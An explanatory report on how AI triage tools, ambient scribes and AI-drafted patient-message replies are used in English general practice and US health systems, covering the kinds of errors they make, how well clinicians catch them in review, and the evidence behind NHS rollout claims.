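# Human oversight and error tracking for AI that handles patient inquiries and clinical documentation

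## How AI tools handle patient messages and clinical notes, and where staff check them

Health services use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of their routine written work. Software sorts patients' requests by urgency, drafts replies to their messages, turns recorded consultations into clinical notes and summarizes long records. Many of the newer tools rely on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. This text tends to read well whether or not it is correct, so health services ask staff to check it before anyone acts on it and use incident reports to catch errors that staff miss.

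The volume of patient messages is one reason for adopting these tools. General practices in England received 9.5 million submissions through online forms in July 2026, 6.1 million of them clinical, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026). The true total is probably higher, because three suppliers sent incomplete data. Pulse (2026) reported that leaders of general practitioners (GPs) had warned that staff now spend more time going through requests, which leaves GPs able to offer fewer face-to-face appointments.

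The other reason is the time that clinicians spend on notes. An AI scribe is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The National Health Service (NHS) also calls it ambient voice technology. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists as a main benefit less administrative work, and so more time for care.

### From online form to filed note

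Maureen Pike, an invented patient, is 66 and has long-term kidney disease. At 7.40 on a Monday morning she fills in her practice's online form. Her left calf has been sore and swollen since a long coach journey on Friday, and she wonders whether she has pulled a muscle. A swollen calf after hours of sitting can be a sign of a deep vein clot, which can travel to the lungs, so a clinician should assess her that day.

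Her form first goes through triage. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes triage as using the information a patient gives at first contact to rank cases by urgency and direct each patient to the right care. Patchs, an online consultation product used in English general practice, has an optional AI feature that sorts requests as emergency, urgent or routine based on what the patient typed. According to the University of Manchester's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), staff then see a flag on urgent and emergency cases, and patients receive advice on what to do next, such as going to an emergency department. Screenshots in *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care* (2025) show triage decisions already filled in by the AI and an inbox it has sorted by urgency.

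The practice's staff check the rating. They are well placed to do so because they can read Mrs Pike's whole message and open her record, but the checker may be a receptionist with no clinical training. Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis (2024), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*, acknowledge that non-clinicians may triage differently from clinicians. They also count an AI rating of "urgent" or "emergency" that staff leave unchanged as the practice's decision. That rule is sensible for a trial, but an unchanged rating can mean either that staff agreed with it or that nobody gave it much thought.

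Delays weaken the staff check at this step. Automated advice can reach the patient before anyone at the practice has opened the form. If the inbox lists the most urgent requests first, a request rated too low sits near the bottom, so staff who could correct the mistake see it late.

In Mrs Pike's case the software gets it right, and the practice offers her an appointment at 2.30. A second tool drafts the reply from her message and, depending on the product, parts of her record. The draft gives the appointment time and suggests ibuprofen for the pain in the meantime. The clinician or administrator who sends the reply can compare the draft with the message and with the record. The ibuprofen suggestion looks fine to someone who checks only the message. A reviewer has grounds to remove it only if they open the record and know that ibuprofen can make kidney disease worse.

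AI scribes take in speech and, in some products, context from the health record. They can produce a transcript, a summary laid out to a template, letters to the patient or to a hospital, clinical codes, and suggestions for tasks such as referrals. At 2.30 the GP tells Mrs Pike that an AI scribe will take notes and starts the recording. Mrs Pike mentions that her brother once had a clot in his lung. The GP examines her leg, books an urgent scan and says that if it shows a clot, she will need a blood thinner. The scribe's draft note wrongly records the clot as confirmed: "Deep vein thrombosis, left leg. Start anticoagulant." NHS England warns of a similar mistake, in which a product treats a patient's hypothetical statement as a confirmed diagnosis.

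The GP has to catch any errors in the AI scribe's note. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record, and tells users to check the note every time, soon enough for "a meaningful review". What the GP can compare the note with depends on the product, and NHS England suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether users can still review the transcript once the note is ready. Reading the whole transcript takes up the time the scribe was supposed to save, but without one the GP has only memory, which is much less reliable by the end of an afternoon clinic.

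Once the GP signs the note, it goes into the record through a direct link or by copying and pasting. Among other risks, pasting can put a correct note in the wrong patient's record. The scribe may also propose clinical codes, which are standard labels from a vocabulary such as SNOMED CT that let computers search records and count diagnoses. Here it proposes the code for deep vein thrombosis. The GP can check the code against the note, but the two agree because both come from the same misreading.

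After sign-off, the practice may delete the recording and the transcript. NHS England advises keeping only the summary unless the organisation needs the rest for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. There are good privacy reasons for deleting them, but doing so removes the only full account of what Mrs Pike and her GP said to each other.

Mrs Pike's scan the next day shows no clot, but the code for thrombosis stays in her record. Six months later she needs a knee operation, and the hospital uses another AI tool to summarise her history, which now includes a thrombosis. A doctor who checks that summary against the record will find that it matches. To discover the error, the doctor would have to read the scan report or ask Mrs Pike.

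### Types of error and other terms

The false thrombosis is a wrong detail, meaning that the draft changes something in the source. The GP mentioned a clot, but only as a possibility. Moving the swelling to her right calf would be a more obvious wrong detail.

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is content that nothing in the source supports, such as "chest clear on examination" when the GP never listened to the patient's chest. Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a review of feedback from patients in England, cites a press report of a consultation in which the recording stopped halfway and the software fabricated the second half.

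An omission is clinically relevant content in the source that the draft leaves out, such as the brother's clot if the note does not mention it. Healthwatch also quotes a patient who said that details entered into an online triage system had failed several times to reach the GP, "which led to things being missed". Omissions are hard for a reviewer to spot from the draft alone, because the reviewer has to remember the missing fact or check the source.

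The boundaries between these categories are unclear. One auditor might class the false thrombosis as a wrong detail and another as a fabrication, which would make their counts less comparable.

Triage errors include under-triage, which rates a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage, which rates it as more urgent. It would have been under-triage if the software had recorded Mrs Pike's calf as a muscle strain that could wait a fortnight. An example of over-triage is when a patient asks for a repeat inhaler, mentions a chest infection from last winter, and the software marks the request as an emergency. Over-triage uses up same-day appointments that other patients need, so it is less safe than it looks.

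Staff also make triage errors when no AI is involved. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), includes an example. A patient with a history of skin cancer was waiting for a non-urgent dermatology appointment and sent a second online request because the skin problem was getting worse. Administrative staff rated it as routine because they assumed the patient was already under follow-up. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer and referred the patient urgently. A fair test of triage software would therefore compare it with what practices do now, not with perfect triage.

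Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as closely as one's own work. NHS England lists it among the risks that organisations using AI scribes need to reduce. Even a conscientious reviewer who has read fifty sound drafts in a row has some reason to expect the next one to be sound, and will probably read it faster.

The detection rate measures how well review works, as the share of erroneous AI outputs that reviewers notice and correct. If 40 drafts contain an error and reviewers correct 30 of them, the detection rate is 75%. Calculating it requires a count of the erroneous drafts that doesn't depend on what the reviewers found. Researchers can get this count by planting errors in the drafts, and clinicians in such experiments miss some of them.

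A patient safety incident is an event in care that harmed a patient or could have. A near miss is an incident that someone or something stopped before it caused harm. On a strict reading, the false thrombosis is a near miss if a GP deletes it before signing. Few GPs are likely to file a report each time they edit a draft, so most near misses of this kind are not recorded outside the software.

A provenance tag marks text in the record as produced by AI, ideally with the product, its version and the original draft. Current practice in England falls well short of this. NHS England calls it good practice to end a letter or summary with a note that an ambient scribe helped write it and a professional has reviewed it. If the scribe is not linked to the clinical system, staff can add the coded term "Audio Dictation" to the entry, but that term does not mention AI or identify the product or version.

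### Checking, auditing and incident reports

NHS England asks organisations that adopt AI scribes to have users approve each output before anyone acts on it, to audit clinical documentation continually, and to review incident reports. These activities find different problems, although people often call all of them human oversight.

Staff review, the check of each output before use, is the only safeguard that can protect the patient the note is about. It works best on errors that conflict with something the reviewer knows or can see. For example, a GP who examined the left leg will probably notice "right leg" in the note. Review works less well on omissions and plausible additions, and automation bias makes it less effective over time. Reviewers also see one note at a time, so if an AI scribe regularly turns "if" into "is", twenty GPs may each correct the mistake once and assume it was a one-off.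 Nobody can learn from their corrections unless the software keeps both the draft and the signed version.

An audit compares a sample of past notes with their source, which can reveal patterns of error and give an error rate. To measure the detection rate as well, the auditor needs the original drafts, because the signed notes show only the errors that reviewers missed. Because recordings are otherwise deleted, an organisation that wants to audit its scribe has to decide beforehand to keep some. Transcripts are a weaker substitute, since anything the software mishears will be wrong in both the transcript and the note. Audits can also miss rare errors. If a serious mistake occurs in one note in 1,000, a sample of 100 notes has about a 90% chance of containing none. An audit also comes too late to stop a bad note from being used, though it may lead someone to correct the record.

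Incident monitoring starts with events that somebody noticed and reported. In England, staff report safety concerns through local systems that feed a national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. Concerns about software that counts as a medical device also go to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. Reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to audit for, including rare and severe ones, and can link cases from different organisations. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) recommends collecting and analysing such incidents systematically and sharing the findings between hospital trusts and suppliers. Healthwatch wants patients to be able to report AI errors directly, which makes sense because the patient is sometimes the only person who knows the record is wrong.

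Incident reports cannot give an error rate because they do not count the outputs that were fine or the errors that nobody saw. HSSIB found that general practice under-reports patient safety incidents, and staff at the practices it visited acknowledged that they did not always report cases in which online tools had contributed to harm or could have. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

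Reports also depend on someone connecting the error to the AI. Suppose the hospital postpones Mrs Pike's knee operation to investigate a thrombosis she never had. A staff member may well report the delay. But without a provenance tag on the original note, they have no reason to suspect that an AI scribe at a GP practice made the error six months earlier, so they will report only a delayed operation.

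## Draft replies to patient messages: how many errors clinicians catch

Researchers in the United States have measured how often clinicians catch errors in one task, replying to patients' messages. They planted errors in AI drafts and counted how many the clinicians corrected.

Many American health systems run a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients write to their clinic. Olsen (2026) reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Clinicians can send the draft as it is, edit it or start again.

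### An experiment with four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the experiment in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians, the American counterparts of GPs, from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician worked through 18 fictitious patient messages that came with AI drafts, changed whatever they thought needed changing, and "sent" the replies. Four of the drafts contained an error, which Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and Medical Economics both describe:

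- One draft misspelt the name of a medicine. Many medicines have similar names, so a patient could look up or ask for the wrong one.
- Another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A patient who followed it might skip a dose or have one at the wrong time.
- A third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, the same danger that Maureen Pike's swollen calf raised, so a patient might wait too long for treatment.
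- The fourth concerned a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, and the draft put the symptoms down to a stomach bug. In ketoacidosis the body runs short of insulin and acids build up in the blood. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to mistake for a bug, but a child who does not get insulin and fluids quickly can die.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only five caught the ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or about 2.7 of the four. One physician caught all four errors.

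Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft, perhaps by softening a phrase or cutting a sentence, and still left the error in. A health service that counts edits as evidence of careful review would overestimate how well its staff check drafts.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced cognitive workload. Although 19 of the 20 had just sent a patient at least one faulty reply, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use. A health system that evaluated this product only by surveying its clinicians would have seen little sign of a problem.

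The experiment was small, so if 15 of 20 physicians missed an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The researchers also chose the four errors, so the results don't show how often a drafting tool makes mistakes, and physicians might be better at spotting other kinds of errors.

The setting could have raised or lowered the number of errors physicians caught. Some may have taken less care than they would at work because the patients were fictitious. But four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and someone who sees errors that often has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one a week.

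The study also had no comparison group, since all 20 physicians worked from drafts. Some of them might have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. So although the physicians missed most of these errors during review, the results don't show how many of those misses the drafts caused.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians missed errors but did not test why. Their explanations come from earlier research on how people work with machines.

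Two of these concern how a draft influences the reader's thinking. Functional fixedness is difficulty seeing alternatives once one has a workable answer, and confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Psychologists also use the term anchoring for the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement. All three fit the ketoacidosis case well. A physician who reads the parent's message without a draft has to ask what might make a child vomit, but one who is given a paragraph about stomach viruses is more likely to ask whether that paragraph is reasonable, which it would be for most vomiting children.

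Fluent writing probably makes this worse, because people often take clear, considerate prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and that sign is unreliable when the prose comes from a language model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged 20 replies, half by physicians and half by the language model GPT-3.5. They rated the model's replies significantly higher for empathy and readability, but found no significant difference in accuracy or relevance.

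Biro and Ratwani also point to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so the physicians had plenty of practice approving good ones. If complacency is a large part of the problem, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as drafting tools improve and make fewer of them.

In a separate simulation of AI scribes, Biro and Ratwani's team found more omissions than fabrications, and they note that omissions can be harder to spot than incorrect content. The planted-error results only weakly support that. The physicians missed the misspelt medicine, which was on the screen, about as often as the ketoacidosis. With 20 participants, a moderate difference between the two could easily have gone undetected.

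Clinicians also have limited time to check drafts. Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, told Connecticut Public that a week's messages can add up to about 500 (*Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, 2026). At that volume, one extra minute of checking per message would take more than eight hours a week. Tired clinicians with a full inbox have reason to skim, but Biro and colleagues did not compare rushed physicians with unhurried ones, so it is unknown how much time pressure affects the number of errors they catch.

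### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

Burdick also co-authored a much larger study, which a team at Dartmouth College presented in July 2026. That study is instead about how closely AI drafts resemble what a clinician would have written.

News reports describe the study as an analysis of 146,000 conversations, each of which is one patient message and one clinician reply. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, began with 610,000 messages that passed through the portal between January 2020 and September 2024. They kept each patient message that started an exchange and received a reply from a clinician, which gave 146,000 pairs from 10,105 patients.

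They used 144,000 of the pairs for training and tested the quality of the drafts on 700 messages from the other 2,000, divided into three sets. The first set held 300 real messages, for which four experienced nurses wrote ideal replies with no time limit. The second held 100 partly synthetic messages with ideal replies from clinicians. The third held 300 real messages with the replies that clinicians had sent at the time.

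The team tested six language models but trained only three on the patient conversations. These were small models that it ran on its own secure server. It gave the three larger ones, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, only the 100 partly synthetic messages, because it did not want to give real patient data to outside products. Connecticut Public reported incorrectly that all six had been trained on the conversations. The portal was not yet using AI drafts, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the impression that it was. No clinician in the study edited a draft for a real patient.

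The researchers instead estimated the editing by splitting each clinician's reply into sentences and having another language model look for matching content in the AI draft. Matching content could stay. Unmatched sentences in the reply counted as additions, and unmatched sentences in the draft counted as deletions. On 50 test examples, the judging model's decisions agreed with human annotators' 96% of the time.

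Suppose a clinician would have written four sentences, and the draft has ten, of which two match. The clinician keeps those two, deletes eight and adds two. A fifth of the draft is usable, which is its precision, and half of the wanted reply is already there, which is its recall. The score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

2 × 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 29% reduction in editing. That percentage rests on an odd comparison, with a clinician who deletes all ten sentences of the draft and then writes four new ones, making 14 changes instead of ten. A clinician starting from a blank page would only write the four sentences. Compared with that, using the draft saves writing two sentences but requires reading the draft and deleting eight.

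Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of the large models, 0.26, with a prompt that described what good replies contain. On average, 20% of its draft was usable, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. The best small model scored 0.25 after extra training. The best method averaged only 0.15 across the small models when their drafts were compared with the replies clinicians had actually sent.

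Clinicians also score low when compared with each other. The researchers took three clinicians' answers to the same 40 messages and treated each answer as a draft for the others, and the average score was 0.24. A low score therefore partly reflects the many acceptable ways to answer a patient. It is also not a count of errors, because a true and harmless sentence counts as a deletion if the clinician would not have included it.

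The content of the drafts is a better indicator of safety. The table shows the share of replies that contained each type of content. The first column covers all three test sets, the second covers only the replies that clinicians had sent in ordinary work, and the third covers the small models before any adaptation.

| Content | Clinicians, all sets | Replies really sent | Unadapted AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
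| Empathy | 85% | 81% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 38% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 27% | 82% |

The drafts offered explanations and treatment far more often than the clinicians did, which the authors warn can lead to over-diagnosis and over-treatment. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft said the medicine might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

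The authors also stress that unadapted models rarely ask questions, but clinicians asked almost as few in the replies they sent on ordinary working days (middle column). They asked plenty when they had unlimited time and a form with a separate box for each type of content. A busy clinician who wouldn't have thought to ask about pregnancy is unlikely to notice that the draft doesn't ask about it.

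The small models' drafts became more like the clinicians' replies after the researchers trained the models on past replies, and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Of the new drafts, 29% asked about symptoms and only 28% contained a medical assessment, both close to the clinicians' averages. It is harder to tell from an automatic score whether the questions were the right ones for each patient.

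### Time saved and time spent checking

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had GPT-4 draft answers to 100 hypothetical patient queries and asked six radiation oncologists to assess them. The oncologists judged 58% of the drafts acceptable to send unedited and about 7% unsafe if left unedited. Faults are easier to find when assessing drafts for a study than when clearing an inbox at the end of the day. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, said in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* that human review is essential but "isn't a single solution".

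Stanford then piloted drafts in live care in 2023. Clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and saved no time (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*).

Later research has largely supported Stanford's result. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

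A more recent evaluation at Columbia University's medical centre in New York had similar results. It covered a drafting tool from Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*, patients got their replies 29.5% faster when clinicians used the tool, but response times across all messages rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced it. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway, in which case the first figure would overstate the tool's benefit. After-hours work did not fall meaningfully.

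Drafts have improved in some respects. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) reports that, in a test on 51 messages, clinicians preferred drafts from two models managed by their own institution to those from Epic's tool, and expected the institution's drafts to need less editing. The differences were largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. This also has a drawback for reviewers, because a warmer and more complete draft looks more trustworthy even if it is only slightly more accurate.

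It is unclear why clinicians feel less burdened when drafts save them little or no time. Perhaps editing is less tiring than writing from scratch, which would be a real benefit for people who answer messages late into the evening. But the work may also feel lighter because clinicians are doing less of it, including less checking. In the planted-error experiment, 80% of physicians agreed that drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and those same physicians missed two thirds of the errors.

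To check a draft carefully, a clinician has to read the patient's message, open the record and decide what the answer should be before comparing it with the draft. That is most of the work of replying, so the draft mainly saves typing. Burdick told Dartmouth that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of the text. These figures are one doctor's impressions, not measurements, but the best scores in his own study are far from meeting that 30% threshold.

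The balance of benefit and risk looks better for administrative messages. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises research by Poursoltan and colleagues, who found that messages interpreting clinical information took longest to edit individually, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many of them. Better scheduling drafts could therefore save many hours at fairly low risk. A clinic that limited AI drafts to bookings and repeat prescriptions would still need to decide what happens when a patient asking for a repeat prescription also mentions chest pain.

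### Helping reviewers catch more

Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines, so that physicians know what to verify, but they have not tested this. Highlighting would probably help physicians catch the misspelt medicine. It could not help them catch the ketoacidosis omission, because the relevant words were not in the draft to highlight, and it might draw attention away from what was missing.

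Another proposal is to make review compulsory. Researchers who interviewed 40 patients at an academic medical centre found that nearly all wanted a clinician to check AI drafts, and most wanted to know when AI had written one. The researchers' recommendations, listed in TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, include record systems that block a reply until someone has reviewed it. This would stop replies going out unseen, but it would not ensure that the reviewer reads them closely. In the planted-error experiment, many of the physicians opened the faulty draft, edited it and still sent the error.

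Seegmiller and colleagues raise the more promising possibility of giving clinicians prompts about what to cover instead of ready-made text. A prompt such as "ask about other symptoms" leaves the clinician to think about the patient and could expose an omission that a finished draft would hide. But the clinician has to write the reply, so a clinic that bought the software to save typing might see little point in prompts.

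Researchers could compare these ideas by planting errors in drafts, randomly assigning clinicians to review them with or without an aid, and counting the errors each group catches. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from a third of errors caught to half, they would need about 130 reviews of faulty drafts per group. That is about 33 clinicians per group if each reviews four faulty drafts, and somewhat more in practice because one clinician's results tend to be similar across drafts. The study would not need to involve real patients, and *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a platform for testing message tools outside live record systems.

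A trial should also record how long reviews take and how often reviewers change drafts that were already correct. An aid that doubles the detection rate but triples review time would be hard to sustain with 500 messages a week. Staff would soon learn to ignore an aid that flags every second sentence.

### How far the American results apply to public services

These experiments and pilots come largely from private non-profit and university health systems in the United States. The tendencies behind the missed errors are not specifically American, and NHS GPs also work through long queues of requests, so it is reasonable to expect that they too would miss a substantial share of errors in fluent drafts. The figure of one third is much less likely to hold elsewhere, because it comes from 20 physicians in one region and only four errors. Anyone who uses it to estimate errors across a whole service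 should try a wide range of values around it.

How many errors are caught also depends on who checks the reply. The planted-error experiment tested physicians, but in an English practice an administrator may send the reply. An administrator could well spot a wrong appointment time faster than a GP. Spotting the clot and the ketoacidosis required clinical knowledge, and most of the physicians missed them despite having it.

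The results on time apply least well, because they depend on the software, who normally answers messages and whether staff do so in paid hours. A public service would have to measure time itself, and could also measure how many errors its staff catch. The original experiment needed only 18 messages and 20 people, so an NHS region could repeat it with its own GPs, nurses and receptionists before buying a drafting tool.

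## Sorting patient requests by urgency in English general practice

Before anyone drafts a reply to a patient, the practice has to decide how soon the patient needs one. If the practice rates a request as less urgent than it is, staff may not read it properly until the patient is much sicker. Some AI tools help with this decision by questioning the patient and recommending a service, while others rank requests the practice has already received.

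### The triage tool in the NHS App

Patients in England use the NHS App to order prescriptions, book appointments and view their records. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, published in July 2026, announced that the app would also get an AI triage tool. The tool asks patients about their problem and adapts its questions to their answers. It can also ask for photos, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). It then either gives clinicians a summary to help them decide whom to see first or directs the patient to a service, such as a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice.

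Adaptive questions address a weakness of online forms. GPs told HSSIB that patients who write in their own words may leave out details a clinician needs. But the GPs also said question-and-answer forms tend to follow a single symptom and miss how a patient's problems connect. The app's questions may therefore work better for a patient with a sore throat than for one with three long-term conditions who feels generally worse.

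Clinicians review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it, according to UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*. This review protects patients only if it happens before they act on the advice, for example by going to a pharmacy. Reviewing all advice would also be hard to sustain nationally. If the app handled as many clinical requests as practices' online forms did in July 2026, spending one minute reviewing each would take about 100,000 hours a month. NHS England's announcement does not mention whether clinicians will still review everything after the trial.

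The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months of the announcement. These patients will all be in London, according to HTN. Every user of the app is due to have the tool by April 2028. Patients will still be able to phone or visit their practice.

### What the Sussex trial measured

The main evidence for the rollout comes from Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients and four sites. NHS England said the trial there reduced the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, helped end the "8am rush" for appointments and maintained patient satisfaction.

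NHS England did not publish the analysis behind this figure at the time. Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* (2026) quotes NHS England's later explanation to journalists that it had used data from the practice's phone system. The analysis compared monthly averages for December 2024 to April 2025, before the tool arrived, with those for the same months a year later. Using the same months was sensible because demand rises in winter. But without a comparison practice, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the tool rather than from other changes at Wealden Ridge that year.

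Trust the Evidence, a newsletter critical of the claim, reports in *The 29% AI miracle statistic* that its two writers complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK. According to the article, the regulator agreed that NHS England should have made the evidence available, and NHS England published supplementary data on 4 September 2026. The data do show a substantial fall in calls entering the queue, about 27.5% after adjustment for working days, which is close to the original figure.

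The data had larger problems, and the regulator upheld the substance of a second complaint. NHS England had counted calls rather than people, so it may have counted a patient who rang three times as three. The totals were monthly, so they could not show what happened at 8am. The practice also seems to have been using AI to manage calls before the baseline period began. If that system answered more calls itself in the second year, fewer would have reached the queue even without the triage tool. The regulator has asked NHS England to clarify which intervention's effect the figure measures, and to identify its evidence on the morning rush and patient satisfaction.

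Meanwhile, health secretary James Murray made a larger claim, saying that the pilot had cut calls in the 8am rush "by about a third", according to LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*.

Call counts, however accurate, do not show whether the tool is safe. If it wrongly sends a patient with a heart attack to a pharmacy for indigestion tablets, that patient leaves the phone queue just as a correctly advised patient would. According to Trust the Evidence's *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026), a separate preprint on the Sussex pilot compared the tool's decisions with GPs' and also covered clinician interviews and patient satisfaction. That comparison is more relevant to safety than the phone data, but overall agreement can hide dangerous mistakes. If GPs rate 2% of requests as urgent, a tool that rates none as urgent will agree with them 98% of the time.

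The pilot practices may also be unusual. An NHS England director said the tool was on trial with "a couple of GP practices" that were already buying AI triage, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. They are probably keener on the technology than most practices, and better prepared for it.

### Tools that rank requests inside the practice

Brown and colleagues, from the universities of Manchester and Cambridge, describe how the AI feature in Patchs ranks patient requests. Without the feature, a Patchs inbox lists the oldest forms first, and a receptionist typically reads them before anyone else. Staff mark a form as an emergency if the patient could come to harm unless someone resolves the problem within 24 hours, and as urgent if the limit is 48 hours. The AI adds these flags as soon as the patient submits the form and moves flagged forms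 to the top of the inbox. Forms it rates as routine stay in date order.

Of 122,504 requests sent to 80 practices through Patchs, staff rated 7,922 (6.5%) as urgent or emergency. About a quarter of these, roughly 2,000, took longer to resolve than the time limit.

Spectra Analytics, which created Patchs, trained the AI on about 44,000 past requests to 52 practices. The software learned to use the patient's text, the type of request, and the patient's age and sex to predict the urgency rating that staff had given each request. Because real patients wrote the training text, the software can handle misspellings such as "struglin for breth".

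In a test on requests held back from training, the AI flagged 84% of those that staff had rated as urgent or emergency (its sensitivity). In 2021, its sensitivity was 94% on 19,805 new requests at 14 practices that had adopted it early. At those rates, it would miss about 475 to 1,270 of the 7,922 requests above.

Both figures measure agreement with practice staff, who may be wrong. If a receptionist and the AI both mistake a clot in the leg for a muscle strain, the AI's measured sensitivity does not fall. Brown and colleagues do not make clear whether staff could see the AI's rating when they made their own. If they could, the 94% would also be too high.

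The researchers do not report specificity (the share of non-urgent requests that the AI correctly leaves unflagged) for either result. Sensitivity means little without it, since a tool that flagged every request would have 100% sensitivity. Spectra Analytics tuned the AI to miss as few urgent requests as possible, which practice staff and patients had said mattered most to them. This kind of tuning usually produces more false alarms.

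The AI's automatic advice can also keep a request from reaching staff. If the AI rates a request as routine, it may show the patient a self-help article from the NHS website, and the patient can then cancel the request. Cancelled requests go into a separate folder that the practice doesn't have to open. If the software had shown Mrs Pike an article on muscle strains and she had cancelled, her practice might never have known about her swollen calf.

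Brown and colleagues designed a trial to test whether the AI reduces delays. They planned to give it to at least 20 practices chosen at random, compare these with at least 20 others over 12 months, and measure what share of urgent and emergency requests each group resolved late. This is a much stronger design than a before-and-after comparison at one practice. The lead investigator works part-time for Spectra Analytics and owns shares in it. To limit the effect of this conflict, the team published its plan in advance, appointed an independent steering committee and committed to reporting negative results.

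The trial counts a request as urgent if staff leave the AI's urgent flag unchanged, which could still make the AI look better than it is. Suppose two practices each receive 100 truly urgent requests and resolve 25 late. The practice without the AI has a delay rate of 25%. In the other, the AI also flags 100 non-urgent requests as urgent, and staff leave the flags unchanged and resolve all 100 requests on time. Its delay rate is 25 out of 200, or 12.5%, although no urgent patient got help sooner. The trial also assumes that patients who cancel after receiving advice found care elsewhere without delay.

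OneAdvanced, which now sells Patchs, advertises in *GP Triage* that responses to urgent requests are twice as fast and that GPs' triage work is reduced by 43%. These are marketing claims, and a buyer should ask for the data behind them.

Patchs leaves the final decision to staff, but Smart Triage rates a request's urgency and books the appointment without staff involvement, according to iatroX's *Rapid Health Smart Triage Review (2026)*, a company blog. If that is right, no staff member can catch an under-triaged request before the patient arrives.

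### How many flags are right

The value of a flag depends heavily on how rare urgent requests are. Suppose practices receive 10,000 requests, 2% of them urgent, and use a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These numbers are illustrative, not results for any product.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not urgent | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

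The tool flags 180 of the 200 urgent requests and misses 20. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 non-urgent requests, because 10% of a very large group is still a lot of requests. The share of flags that are right is:

180 ÷ (180 + 980) ≈ 16%

Even so, the tool makes urgent requests much easier to find. Staff who read the flagged requests first will find 180 urgent cases in 1,160 forms. If they went in order of arrival, they would have to read about 9,000 to find as many.

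Staff may stop taking flags seriously because five out of six are false alarms. A receptionist who handles 30 flags in a morning can expect about 25 to be unnecessary. After a few weeks, glancing at a flag and downgrading it will feel reasonable and will usually be correct, but some of the 180 urgent requests that the tool found could then wait despite being flagged.

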